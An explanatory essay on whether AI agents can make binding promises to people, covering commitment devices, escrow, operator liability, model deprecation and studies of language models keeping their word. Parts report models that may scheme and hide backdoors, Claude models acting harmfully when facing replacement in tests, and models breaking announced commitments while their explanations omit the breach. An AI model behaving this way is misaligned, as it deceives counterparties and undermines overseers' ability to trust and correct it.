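# How an AI could make binding promises to people, and how to judge them

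## What makes a promise believable

A promise is credible when the recipient has reason to think that keeping it will be the promiser's best or only option. Between people, that reason usually comes from a court, a deposit or the prospect of doing business again. The source of that reason is less obvious when the promiser is an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it act, including by hiring people if it has a payment account. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a model that only answers a prompt.

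A small market for this already exists. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could pay people to run errands in the physical world. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) cites the site's own count of 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Most of the jobs are small. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists $100 for holding up a sign in a crowded place and $5 for a photograph. The article judges the platform to be probably a gimmick, but workers are paid only after the work is done, as in far larger deals.

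### The side that performs first

Suppose a translator delivers a finished text before being paid. Before delivery, the client needs the text and has good reason to promise payment. After delivery, the client gains nothing more from that job by paying. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that if a promise is useful to the promiser only because it influences what the other side does, there is no general reason to expect the promiser to keep it once the other side has acted. A translator who foresees this may turn the job down, even though both sides would have gained from it.

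The standard way to make a promise believable goes back to the economist Schelling (1956), who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a party can gain by giving up options. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If he just insists on $16,000, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he will go no higher is now true, and the seller can see that.

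Being open to a lawsuit can make a promise believable. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and Schelling explains why this apparent burden is useful: "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." A borrower whom the courts can't reach will struggle to find a lender. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear silence. Both want the deal, but they may find no way to make the oath binding.

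A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it impossible to break a promise or penalizes the promiser for breaking it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post on how advanced AI systems might bargain, uses the standard example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver has to see this, because a device that the other side cannot see does not change its expectations. The strength of a device also depends on who can undo it. In the house example, the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would free the buyer again. Somebody can usually change an AI agent's instructions or switch it off, so a promise that binds only the agent may bind very little.

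### Three promises to a translator

Three invented cases will serve as examples from here on. In each, an AI agent wants a translator's help now and offers something later.

- **Promise A:** $3,000 on delivery of a finished translation.
- **Promise B:** $1,000 a year for five years after the job.
- **Promise C:** political or business backing at some later date, in return for help now.

Promise A is an ordinary freelance contract, except that the client is an AI. Promise B's debt lasts long enough for a good deal to change on the client's side. Promise C has no price or date, and it may be hard to tell whether the AI has kept it. Schelling gives the example of a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". No observer can reliably measure whether it complied. He recommends rewriting the bargain in terms of something observable, even if that is only a stand-in for what the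 parties care about. For promise C, this could mean naming a particular contract or public endorsement, with a deadline.

### When breaking pays

A simple comparison captures the promiser's temptation. Let *g* be what the promiser gains by breaking the promise, *p* the chance that somebody finds the breach and punishes it, *C* the collateral the promiser then loses, and *V* the value of the future dealings it then loses. Collateral, also called a bond or stake, is something of value that the promiser forfeits on a breach. Keeping the promise means forgoing *g*. Breaking it secures *g* at an average cost of *p* times everything at stake. So breaking pays when

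*g* > *p* × (*C* + *V*).

If promise A has no collateral and a breach has a nine-in-ten chance of being detected and punished, then *g* = 3,000, *p* = 0.9 and *C* = 0. Keeping the promise is the better choice only if *V* exceeds 3,000 / 0.9, or about $3,333. If the client makes $500 on each translation it buys, it has to expect at least seven more such jobs, with this translator or with others who would hear of the breach. If the chance of punishment drops to one in two, the threshold rises to $6,000.

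For promise B, the value of future dealings needed to prevent default falls each year. A client that defaults before the first payment keeps $5,000, so at the same *p* those dealings must be worth more than about $5,556. Before the last payment, defaulting would save the client only $1,000, and the threshold is about $1,111. But *p* and *V* can also fall over those years. The client may have stopped buying translations, or the translator may no longer know whom to pursue. For promise C, nobody can estimate *g* with any confidence, and the promise's vagueness lowers *p*.

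Myerson gives an example of where *V* can come from and how it can fail. Two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly they get 30 each, and a player who turns aggressive against a friendly partner gets 50, a gain of 20. Suppose they play twice, and one promises to be friendly in the second round if the other is friendly in the first. The promise is worthless, because nothing comes after the second round and each player does better by being aggressive there. Myerson then replaces the second round with a game that has two stable patterns, a good one worth 50 to each player and a bad one worth 20. If both players expect first-round aggression to lead to the bad pattern, cheating gains 20 now and loses 30 later, so both stay friendly in the first round. In the notation above, *g* is 20, *V* is 30, *C* is zero and *p* is 1, since each player sees what the other did.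 If a player cares less about the later round, *V* shrinks in proportion, and the player will cheat once they value a later unit at less than two thirds of a present one.

For the translator, future dealings deter a breach only if there will be some and the other side would withdraw them, so a client about to leave the market has no *V* to lose.

The comparison assumes that the promiser cares only about the sums involved and is indifferent to risk. An honest client may pay even when cheating would be profitable, and a careless one may forget to pay even when paying is in its interest. The inequality measures how strong the temptation to cheat is, which is usually the part the other side can influence.

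### What each device changes

Escrow can remove *g*, the client's gain from refusing to pay. A third party or a program holds the $3,000 from the start and releases it once the translator meets the agreed conditions. The program is often a smart contract, which holds assets on a blockchain and moves them by rules its users can read. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a version in which the software releases the payment on proof that the work is complete, with no further approval from the client. An evaluator, which can be a person, a program or another model, still has to decide whether the translation is finished and good enough. If the client can get its $3,000 back by persuading the evaluator to reject the translation, it can again gain by not paying.

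Collateral raises *C*. If the client in promise A posts a $2,000 bond, its future dealings need only be worth about $1,333. If it has no future dealings to lose, the bond alone has to exceed $3,333, which is more than the price of the job, because one breach in ten goes unpunished. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that agents taking on work deposit money before they start, which they forfeit if a panel of human experts or AI agents rules against them. In the translator's case the client would have to post the bond, and AI clients have less reason to volunteer one than agents looking for work do.

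Reputation, which is what others expect of a party given the record of its past conduct, supplies *V*. A party that breaks a promise to one translator can also lose the trust of everyone who reads that record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes lowering an agent's score even for errors discovered after payment, so that the agent still has something to lose then. Reputation needs accurate monitoring and players patient enough to care about later rounds, as Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall*, a paper on machines that can commit to forgetting.

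Inspection can make a promise believable without changing any of the four quantities. The translator, or someone she trusts, examines the program to learn what it will do, including whether it will pay when cheating would be profitable. One form of inspection is attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which program is running on it. Schlegel and Sun note that a reader may not be able to inspect all of the code, and that the owner may alter it afterwards.

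Two parties can also make their promises more believable without a third party by splitting the exchange into small instalments. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, and who each fear that the other will cheat. If they take turns making many small gifts, neither ever risks more than one instalment. The translator could likewise deliver in ten parts at $300 each. The client would then gain only $300 from any single default, and for most of the job would also lose the rest of the text. The last part is still vulnerable, as in Myerson's two-round game, because no further chapters are at stake. A strict reasoner would apply the same logic backwards through all ten parts, so it helps to have some bond or reputation to cover the last one.

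Asking for a higher price to offset doubt about a promise gives the other side more to gain by breaking it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses the reverse case, in which people make promises to AI systems that may be plotting against them, and argues that an AI unsure whether people will follow through would need more generous terms as compensation. A translator who puts the chance of payment at 80% could likewise ask for $3,750 instead of $3,000. But this raises *g*, the client's gain from not paying, by $750, and the future dealings needed to hold the client to its word rise from $3,333 to about $4,167.

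### Weights, versions, instances and operators

A human client's promise clearly enough comes from that person, but an AI agent's promise could come from at least four things: the weights, the model version, the instance or the operator. The weights are a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a language model responds to any input. A version is one trained set of weights that a company releases under a name and later replaces. An instance is one running copy of a version, with its own conversation and memory. A company can run thousands of instances of one version at once, and one instance has no access to what another has promised unless someone has connected them. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and can change or stop it.

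The translator deals with an instance, which may not be around for long. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, start from a chatbot that tells a user "I will remind you tomorrow" although it will not run again until the user writes. They call a promise empty when nothing in the agent's tools or running environment can carry it out, and they distinguish three ways this can happen, each with a counterpart in the translator's case. An agent with no payment account cannot keep promise A. An agent with an account but no way to start itself up next year cannot keep promise B, and an agent that says its company's director will lend support cannot keep promise C unless it has some way of committing the director. Tang and colleagues add that a promise the agent can keep still needs anchoring, which means that the agent uses the relevant tool in the same turn, for example to schedule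 the task. The incentive comparison between *g* and *p* × (*C* + *V*) matters only if the agent can do what it promised.

### Whose goals are behind the promise

If an agent makes the promise on its operator's behalf, the operator holds the money, the bond and the reputation, so the translator should consider how tempted the operator would be to break the promise. This is probably the usual situation today. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reports that people still appear to set up or test many of the jobs on RentAHuman, so it is unclear how autonomous the hiring agents are. An agent acting for an operator is not necessarily neutral. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a hired shopping agent that steers its client towards its own provider's products.

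The other possibility is an AI that pursues goals of its own, meaning that its actions consistently steer towards some outcome that its operator did not ask for and might not want. This describes the AI's behaviour without implying human-like understanding or intent, a distinction Reid and colleagues also draw for words such as "planning" and "negotiating". It is much harder to say what such an AI stands to lose. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for running commerce between agents on blockchains, points out that no one can take an agent to court or compel it to testify, and that termination is the only meaningful consequence it faces for a breach. An AI on its own therefore lacks the power to promise that Schelling's corporation gained by being open to lawsuits, though the people or companies behind it may still be liable. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that even if the law did assign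 obligations to an agent, those obligations alone would not give it a reason to care about breaking them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI indifferent to human preferences probably would not value promise-keeping for its own sake, so people should not make deals with it while it is weak and expect it to honour them once it is strong.

Whether that is right depends partly on the AI's goals, which nobody can yet determine with confidence. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* explains why. Developers make AI systems more capable mainly by training larger models in richer environments, and they have made much less progress in understanding how the resulting systems work, so the systems may end up as opaque as brains. The post adds that people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to judging one another, and an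 AI built by other means might be worse than a person at showing that it is sincere. The translator therefore cannot be sure how much the AI cares about losing a bond or damaging its record, or whether it cares at all. If it does not, the *C* and *V* that she has calculated in dollars are wrong.

The uncertainty about identity would remain even if the AI's goals were fully known. *V* deters a breach only if the party that breaks the promise also loses the future business, and *p* depends on there being someone left to punish. By the third year of promise B, the instance that made the offer may no longer exist, the operator may have moved its agents to a newer model version, and another company may have bought the operator. Each remaining party could claim that somebody else made the promise.

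## Finding out who is making the promise

When an AI agent offers a translator $1,000 a year for five years, any of six parties could end up owing the money, or none of them. The operator, the model version and the instance are already familiar. The developer, which is the company that trained the model, may know nothing about the job. The agent may pay from an account, or with a cryptographic key, that outlasts any particular program. And a successor model will probably be doing the agent's work by the time the later payments fall due. For promise B, the six compare like this:

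| Candidate | What it can promise | What it can lose | Around for the fifth payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Anything a person or company can promise | Money, customers, a lawsuit | Usually, unless it closes or changes hands |
| Developer | Only what it agrees to itself | A great deal, but seldom over another firm's debt | Probably |
| Model version | Nothing in law, though its training shapes how its instances behave | Nothing a creditor can seize | Probably out of service, though the weights may survive |
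| Instance | Something it can finish now, such as a transfer | Nothing once its conversation ends | Almost certainly not |
| Account or key | The money it controls today | That balance | Yes, but perhaps empty or in other hands |
| Successor model | Nothing before its release | Nothing a creditor can seize | Yes, until its own replacement |

The operator is the strongest candidate, mostly because courts already have ways of holding people and companies to their word.

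### The operator's legal responsibility

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot said that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after flying if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the two flights, applied for the refund within a week of the first booking, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. An Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree.

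The dispute ended in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

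This is encouraging for the translator, but her case would differ. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation rather than treating the chatbot's answer as a contract. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, a careless and misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Damages aim to put people where they would have been without the false statement. For Moffatt, that was the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare. If the translator sued on the same ground over promise A, she might recover only the value of other work she had turned down. She would need a contract to claim the $3,000 itself.

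Nobody disputed that the chatbot was Air Canada's, since it was on the airline's own website and Moffatt had a screenshot. But an agent that writes to the translator from a free email account gives her no such link to a company. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so that defence failed. A better-prepared company might have used its terms to make a stronger defence. Business Law Today adds that the ruling is not a court decision, but takes the case as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do.

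The closest thing to international rules for automated contracts is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, approved in July 2024 by UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws for countries to adopt. UNCITRAL (2025) contains the text and a detailed guide. The law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review each step. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because no human reviewed it or intervened in its formation, and article 6 gives contracts written in computer code the same protection.

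Article 7 sets out how to decide whose act the agent's promise was. If the two sides have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise the act belongs to the person who used the system to make the promise. The guide interprets this as the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors may include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was, and what is customary in the trade. That person need not have known what the system was doing at the time, and cannot disown the action just because its outcome was unexpected.

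Under this approach, the AI never makes the promise. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. It also separates attribution from liability, so article 7 identifies the person behind the promise and ordinary contract law determines what that person owes. A promise can still fail under ordinary law for other reasons, such as terms that are too uncertain, which is a serious problem for promise C.

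Under UNCITRAL's wording of the Model Law's optional article 8, the other side cannot rely on an automated action if the party behind the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it. Promise A is an ordinary fee for an ordinary job, so the operator would struggle to use this defence. Few clients pay for one translation over five years, so under promise B an operator might plausibly claim that the agent had acted unexpectedly and that the translator should have noticed. The defence would be stronger still for promise C, in which an agent offers its company's political backing. For B and C, an email from a human manager confirming the offer would remove most of the doubt.

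None of this binds anyone until a country enacts it, so the translator still has to look up the rules where she and the operator live. In June, UNCITRAL (2026) listed the Model Law among six texts on electronic commerce whose provisions it was compiling. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are also drafting standard terms for contracts between businesses, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute had not approved their version of 28 May. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper from November, similarly describes current arrangements, in which liability falls on a responsible person after the act. Proposals to give AIs contract rights of their own would change this.

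### Whom the operator works for, and what the developer owes

The person running the agent may be acting for somebody else. For example, a freelancer might use an agent to find translators for a publisher. The Model Law leaves the existing law of agency in place for such cases, and according to the guide, the user of a system may well be working on another person's behalf. So besides asking the agent who runs it, the translator needs to find out who the client is and whether the freelancer has authority to commit the client's money.

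The developer of the agent's model owes the translator money only if it runs the agent itself or has separately agreed to guarantee the debt. People may mistake the developer for the one making the promise because it is often large and well known, and an agent may introduce itself by the name of the developer's product. But a translator who hears from "a Claude agent" learns at most which company's model produced the message. The Model Law does not cover the relationship between someone who uses a system and the firm that supplies it as a service. The user may have a claim against the supplier if the system malfunctions, but that does not make the supplier a party to the translation job.

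The developer can stop the agent from paying. Most agents send each step of their work to a model on the developer's servers, and Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) point out in *Trustless Autonomy* that the developer can therefore halt an agent instantly by banning its account or withdrawing the model. The operator would still owe the translator her money, but the payments would stop if the operator relied on the agent to send them.

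### When nobody stands behind the agent

Hu and colleagues interviewed experts, founders and developers about agents built to run without an operator's control. Such an agent holds the private keys to its own cryptocurrency wallet. These are secret numbers that let whoever has them sign messages and move the funds. Builders can store the keys in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The best-known early example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey created as a performance art experiment. It ran a Twitter account and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Hu and colleagues cite a total market value of $10 billion for such agents by December 2024, though they acknowledge that the market is speculative.

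If the client in promise A is an agent like this, the strongest-link test still applies, because somebody launched the agent and somebody may be profiting from it. But if those people are anonymous, the translator can describe her debtor without being able to find them. Hu and colleagues report that critics of these agents worry about "accountability voids". Reid and colleagues distinguish settings by how much common governance the agents in them share. No central authority governs agents on the open internet, whereas a shared platform can at least have agreed rules. A translator who finds the job on a platform that checks its clients' identities is therefore better placed than one who finds it through a direct message. An entry in an online registry of agents helps only if it can be traced to a person.

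The translator can treat the key as a kind of counterparty. If she has two messages signed with the same key, she knows that a holder of that key signed both. She does not know who it was, whether the same program was in control each time, or whether someone has copied or sold the key since. On a public blockchain she can often see the wallet's balance too. A wallet with $3,000 in it has enough to pay for promise A today, but unless something locks the money in place, the holder can move it a minute after she starts work. The balance is very little help in judging promise B, since the last $1,000 isn't due for five years.

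If an agent runs on open weights, which anyone can download, its developer can't switch it off. The agent is therefore more likely to still be running when a payment is due. But no company can stop the agent if it is dishonest, and a client that keeps running is no use to the translator if she can't make it pay.

### Whether one copy's promise binds the others

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, opens with an invented case in which an AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself and investigators must trace responsibility through several other companies' agents. Before they can assign blame, they have to work out how many AI actors there were. The paper calls the practical part of this problem "thin" identity, the link between an AI's actions and a human principal. Making that link requires telling AIs apart. Otherwise, investigators may blame one AI's principal for what another AI did.

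It can be hard to tell who is making a promise, because an agent can create other agents as it works. *Law at the Speed of AI* distinguishes sub-agents, which do part of a task and often disappear when it ends, from copies that persist and go on to other work. An agent can currently create both without registering them or recording the legal authority under which each one acts. The "client" messaging the translator might be a sub-agent that will no longer exist by the time she delivers her work.

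If every copy works for one known operator, she can mostly ignore this. The operator owes the $3,000 whichever copy made the offer, just as a shop honours a price that any of its cashiers quoted. Copies matter when the AI is pursuing goals of its own, or when it promised to behave in a certain way, which an operator can't fulfil by paying money.

Two instances with the same weights may treat a promise made by one of them differently, even if both have a record of it. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent's identity emerges from the text that defines its role, its memory and its interactions with its surroundings, all of which can differ between instances of one version. Current models are also sensitive to context, so the same version may act as though it wants one thing when writing code and another when negotiating, or change its behaviour after a small change in wording.

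How consistent an AI needs to be depends on what it offers. Redwood Research discusses deals in which a developer pays a model that may be plotting against it. The developer might want evidence, such as the location of a flaw that the model deliberately left in some software. One instance can reveal this in a single conversation, and the developer can check it immediately, so it doesn't matter if the next instance would have refused.

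Useful work is more demanding. Months of honest safety research could require many instances to cooperate across many tasks, although a few instances might be enough to write a small set of training examples. A promise not to seize power is the most demanding, because nearly all instances that could do serious damage would have to keep it for a long time, and the developer might not be able to tell whether they were. The model can make this promise more believable by giving something up, for example by revealing a back door it could have used later, but the developer would still not know whether there was another.

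Suppose each instance keeps a given promise 99% of the time, independently of the others. A deal that needs one instance to comply then succeeds 99% of the time, one that needs a hundred to comply succeeds about 37% of the time, and one that needs a thousand succeeds about 0.004% of the time. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because instances with the same weights tend to behave alike and so often succeed or fail together. But that similarity also means that an argument that gets one instance to break the promise is likely to work on many of the others.

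Some of this seems fixable. A developer or operator can give more instances a chance to know about the promise by setting up a shared long-term memory, letting the instances discuss the deal with one another, or including the deal in the model's training data. But Hu and colleagues note that an agent's stored memories can decay and that attackers can insert false ones, so the translator should not let the agent's memory be the only record of what it owes her.

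Promise A needs very little consistency, since a single instance can send the $3,000. Promise B needs some instance to act in each of five years, or a payment arrangement that doesn't depend on instances. Promise C could mean a single endorsement on a named date, which one instance might deliver. But if it means the company's agents will favour the translator whenever a chance arises, nearly all of them have to remember and agree, so it has the same weakness as the promise not to seize power.

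### When the model retires

Model versions have short working lives. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page shows that the company retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 twelve months after the dates in their names. Claude Opus 4 lasted thirteen months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fourteen. Some older models lasted longer, including Claude 3 Haiku at about 25 months. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail.

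Suppose the operator in promise B starts with a new model and switches only when it has to, every fourteen months. The payments are due in months 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60, and the switches come in months 14, 28, 42 and 56, so a different model version would be responsible for each of the five payments. If the operator forgot to switch, the agent would stop working, and the translator could miss a payment without anyone having decided to cheat her.

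A retired model may still be running somewhere. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, but it left software developers' access to them unchanged at that time. It had withdrawn GPT-4o once before and restored it after some paying users complained. The version behind an agent could therefore remain in one product after being removed from another, and the translator has no influence over either.

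In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it will interview the model about its development and use and record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but it does not commit to acting on them. Anthropic's reasons are that some Claude models took harmful actions in test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, that users grow attached to particular models, that researchers want to study old ones, and that models might conceivably have interests that matter morally.

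A developer that keeps an old model's weights could run the model again. That could matter if people have promised something to the model itself, such as payment for revealing evidence of its own misbehaviour, because there would still be a model to pay. The developer could also study later how the old model would have behaved.

Preserving the weights does much less for someone to whom the old model made a promise. Even if the model was trustworthy, once revived it would not know about its deal with the translator unless somebody had saved the conversation and gave it back, because the deal was made after training and is not in the weights. It would also have no access to the operator's money unless the operator granted it again. Anthropic has not promised to run the model on request, and its commitment to preserve the weights lasts only as long as the company does.

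Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website and, on request, to developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its retirement interview the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic arranged for it to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic staff review the essays, post them by hand and can veto them, though they say they will rarely do so. If Opus 3 had promised a reader an essay every week, the reader would have been depending on Anthropic's staff to get it. Anthropic has not committed to making similar arrangements for every model.

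The successor is an odd candidate because it had no part in the deal. It may inherit the old agent's role, files and payment account, and an operator can instruct it to honour earlier promises. Without that instruction, whether it honours them depends on its training, which happened separately and may have changed how it handles promises. The translator has no particular reason to think that a newer model treats an older one's promises as binding, even when both share a family name.

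### How people have dealt with changing counterparties

Human organisations have long had a similar problem, because employees resign, retire and forget. They usually solve it by making the organisation itself the party to the contract. When a manager signs for a company and then leaves, the company is still bound by the contract. This is the closest match to an operator replacing one model with another, and it explains why the operator's name matters much more than the model's.

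Companies change hands, however. If a buyer acquires a company's shares, the company normally keeps its debts. If the buyer takes only the brand, the customer list and the software, the debts often stay with the old company. The translator could find that the agent still answers messages under the same name, but the firm that owes her $3,000 has no assets left.

The economist Steven Tadelis studied a related danger in *What's in a Name?* (1999). In his model, a firm's owner can sell its name, and customers cannot see when the sale takes place. He showed that no stable outcome exists in which only good firms buy good names, because worse firms would also gain from buying a name that customers trusted completely. Being able to sell the name also gives the owner a reason to protect it until the sale, which softens the last-round problem in Myerson's two-round game. An AI product can change behind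 its name without a sale, as when OpenAI changed the models behind ChatGPT in February 2026 and kept the name.

Jean Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, considered groups whose members come and go. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge the member by the group's past. New members can suffer for what their predecessors did, long after the predecessors have left. When the group's reputation is poor, newcomers gain less from behaving honestly, so the bad reputation can sustain itself.

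Instances of a model version fit this pattern up to a point. Outsiders can rarely tell one instance from another, so they will judge them all by the version or the brand. But a human member of a group builds at least a partial personal record, while an instance that cheats the translator and then ends has no later career in which to face the consequences. Other instances and the operator face them instead, and this deters the cheating instance only if its training or instructions make it take those consequences into account. When a version is retired, it is also hard to decide what a new version should inherit from its record.

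Avner Greif's *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange* (2006) describes how European trading towns in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries held their merchants liable for one another. If a merchant from one town defaulted on a debt in another, the court there could seize the goods of any other merchant from his town, unless the town compensated the lender. The lender needed to know which town the borrower came from, but did not need to know him personally or expect to see him again. The borrower's town had good reason to discipline its members. Greif argues that the system declined partly because towns grew and it became easier to lie about where one belonged.

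The equivalent for AI agents would make an operator's whole fleet answerable for each agent's promises. If one agent defaulted, the translator could claim against money that the operator had placed with any of its other agents. As in the thirteenth century, the arrangement would be weak without a reliable way of proving who belongs to the group. The problem would probably be worse for AI agents, because an operator can create a new one in seconds and deny any connection with the old one.

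### What to name in promise B

Suppose the agent acts for a publisher called Harbour Books Ltd. The translator is about to accept $1,000 a year for five years, and she wants the debt to survive everything that could happen to the agent in that time. The agreement could contain the following:

- The debtor is Harbour Books Ltd, with its registration number, its country and the signature of a person who has authority to bind it. The agent appears only as the channel through which the offer came.
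- Any message from a listed address, or signed with a listed key, counts as Harbour's own act, whichever model or instance wrote it. Where the Model Law applies, article 7 gives effect to an agreed procedure like this.
- Replacing, retiring or switching off the model changes nothing about the debt.
- Harbour's bank sends $1,000 on the same date each year by standing order, so that no instance has to remember.
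- If Harbour closes or sells the business, everything still unpaid falls due at once. If this happens after two payments, she can claim $3,000 immediately, while there may still be money to claim.
- A second company, such as Harbour's parent, guarantees the payments.
- Each side keeps a signed copy, and Harbour names a human contact and tells her if that contact changes.

The signature also answers the defence in article 8, since Harbour could hardly call the offer unexpected after one of its managers had signed it.

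The guarantor costs Harbour little and could be worth a lot to the translator. If Harbour has a one-in-ten chance of disappearing each year, and always pays while it exists, she should expect 900 + 810 + 729 + 656 + 590, or about $3,686 of the $5,000. If a guarantor has the same yearly risk, independent of Harbour's, the chance that at least one of them still exists is 99% in the first year and 83% in the fifth, and her expected total rises to about $4,594. Neither total depends on the model version. A parent and its subsidiary often fail together, so the true figure for a parent's guarantee would lie between these two totals.

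If the agent cannot fill in the first item, good drafting elsewhere will not help much. The translator can still work for money she receives before she starts. But unless something outside the agent's control has secured the later payments, she should treat the $5,000 as worth close to nothing when she decides whether to take the job.

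## How far to trust an AI's bare word

Suppose the translator has only the agent's statement that it will pay, with no signed contract, guarantor or money set aside. Economists call this cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and that nothing enforces. Researchers have begun to measure whether language models keep their word in such cases, using short games with fixed payoffs and longer simulations of running a shop. The models often break their word, but how often depends heavily on the situation, so a single honesty score for a model would mean very little.

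### Announcements in one-round games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six standard one-round games from economics, each with three to five players. The prompt told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, instructed it to maximise its payout, and asked for its real move. The rules had no penalty for departing from the announcement. The researchers asked each model five times for every distinct combination of announcements and took its most common answer. On average, that answer differed from the model's announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Most models fell between 54% and 68%, but Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, was at 29%.

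That headline figure includes some harmless changes of plan, so the study sorts deviations by how they affect the player's own payoff and the group, assuming that everyone else keeps their word. In one game, three players on a joint project each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each receives $3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 times their own effort. The study measures the group's welfare by the lowest effort.

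| Announced effort | Others announced | Actual effort | Player's payoff | Lowest effort | Kind of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 | Rises from −$2 to $2 | Stays at 2 | Win-win |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 | Rises from −$2 to $1 | Falls from 2 to 1 | Selfish |
| 1 | 3 and 3 | 5 | Falls from $1 to −$1 | Rises from 1 to 3 | Altruistic |
| 1 | 3 and 3 | 0 | Falls from $1 to $0 | Falls from 1 to 0 | Sabotaging |

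When a win-win deviation was available, the models took it 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for selfish deviations, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones. The translator should care most about selfish deviations, such as a client taking her translation without paying the $3,000. A win-win deviation is more like promising a cheque and sending a bank transfer instead.

So the figure closest to her situation is lower than the headline figure, but it doesn't show the large differences between models. In another game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each token held back benefits the player but leaves less for the group. Qwen3-30B kept its word every time, while GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B gave less than they had announced in about 83% of cases. A player that always gave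 nothing would fall short equally often, because one in six announcements was zero.

The researchers then asked another model, GPT-5.1, to grade the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements by how openly each acknowledged the change. About half received the lowest grade because they did not mention the announcement. The share with the lowest grade ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. In a game where players share a lake, for example, GPT-5-nano announced that it would catch one fish and then caught five. It explained only that the lake could sustain that catch.

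This is weak evidence about what the models were in some sense aware of. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, and some developers filter the reasoning that outsiders can see. In one of the study's examples, Qwen3-30B wrote in favor of keeping a promise to catch no fish, but its recorded choice was five. Still, someone who reads an agent's messages for signs of bad faith may well find none, even when the agent is about to break its word.

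### Ten rounds with a private plan

In the one-round study, the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models were going against statements they had not chosen to make. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and chose its move after reading everyone's announcements. It then saw what the others had done and gave each of them a trust score from 1 to 5, which it saw again when planning the next round.

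When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of announcements they broke varied enormously from game to game:

| Model | Lowest share broken | Highest share broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, joint project | 62%, a game where someone must volunteer |
| GPT-5.2 | 15%, joint project | 97%, splitting a restaurant bill |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10%, fishing | 99%, going to a bar that may be crowded |

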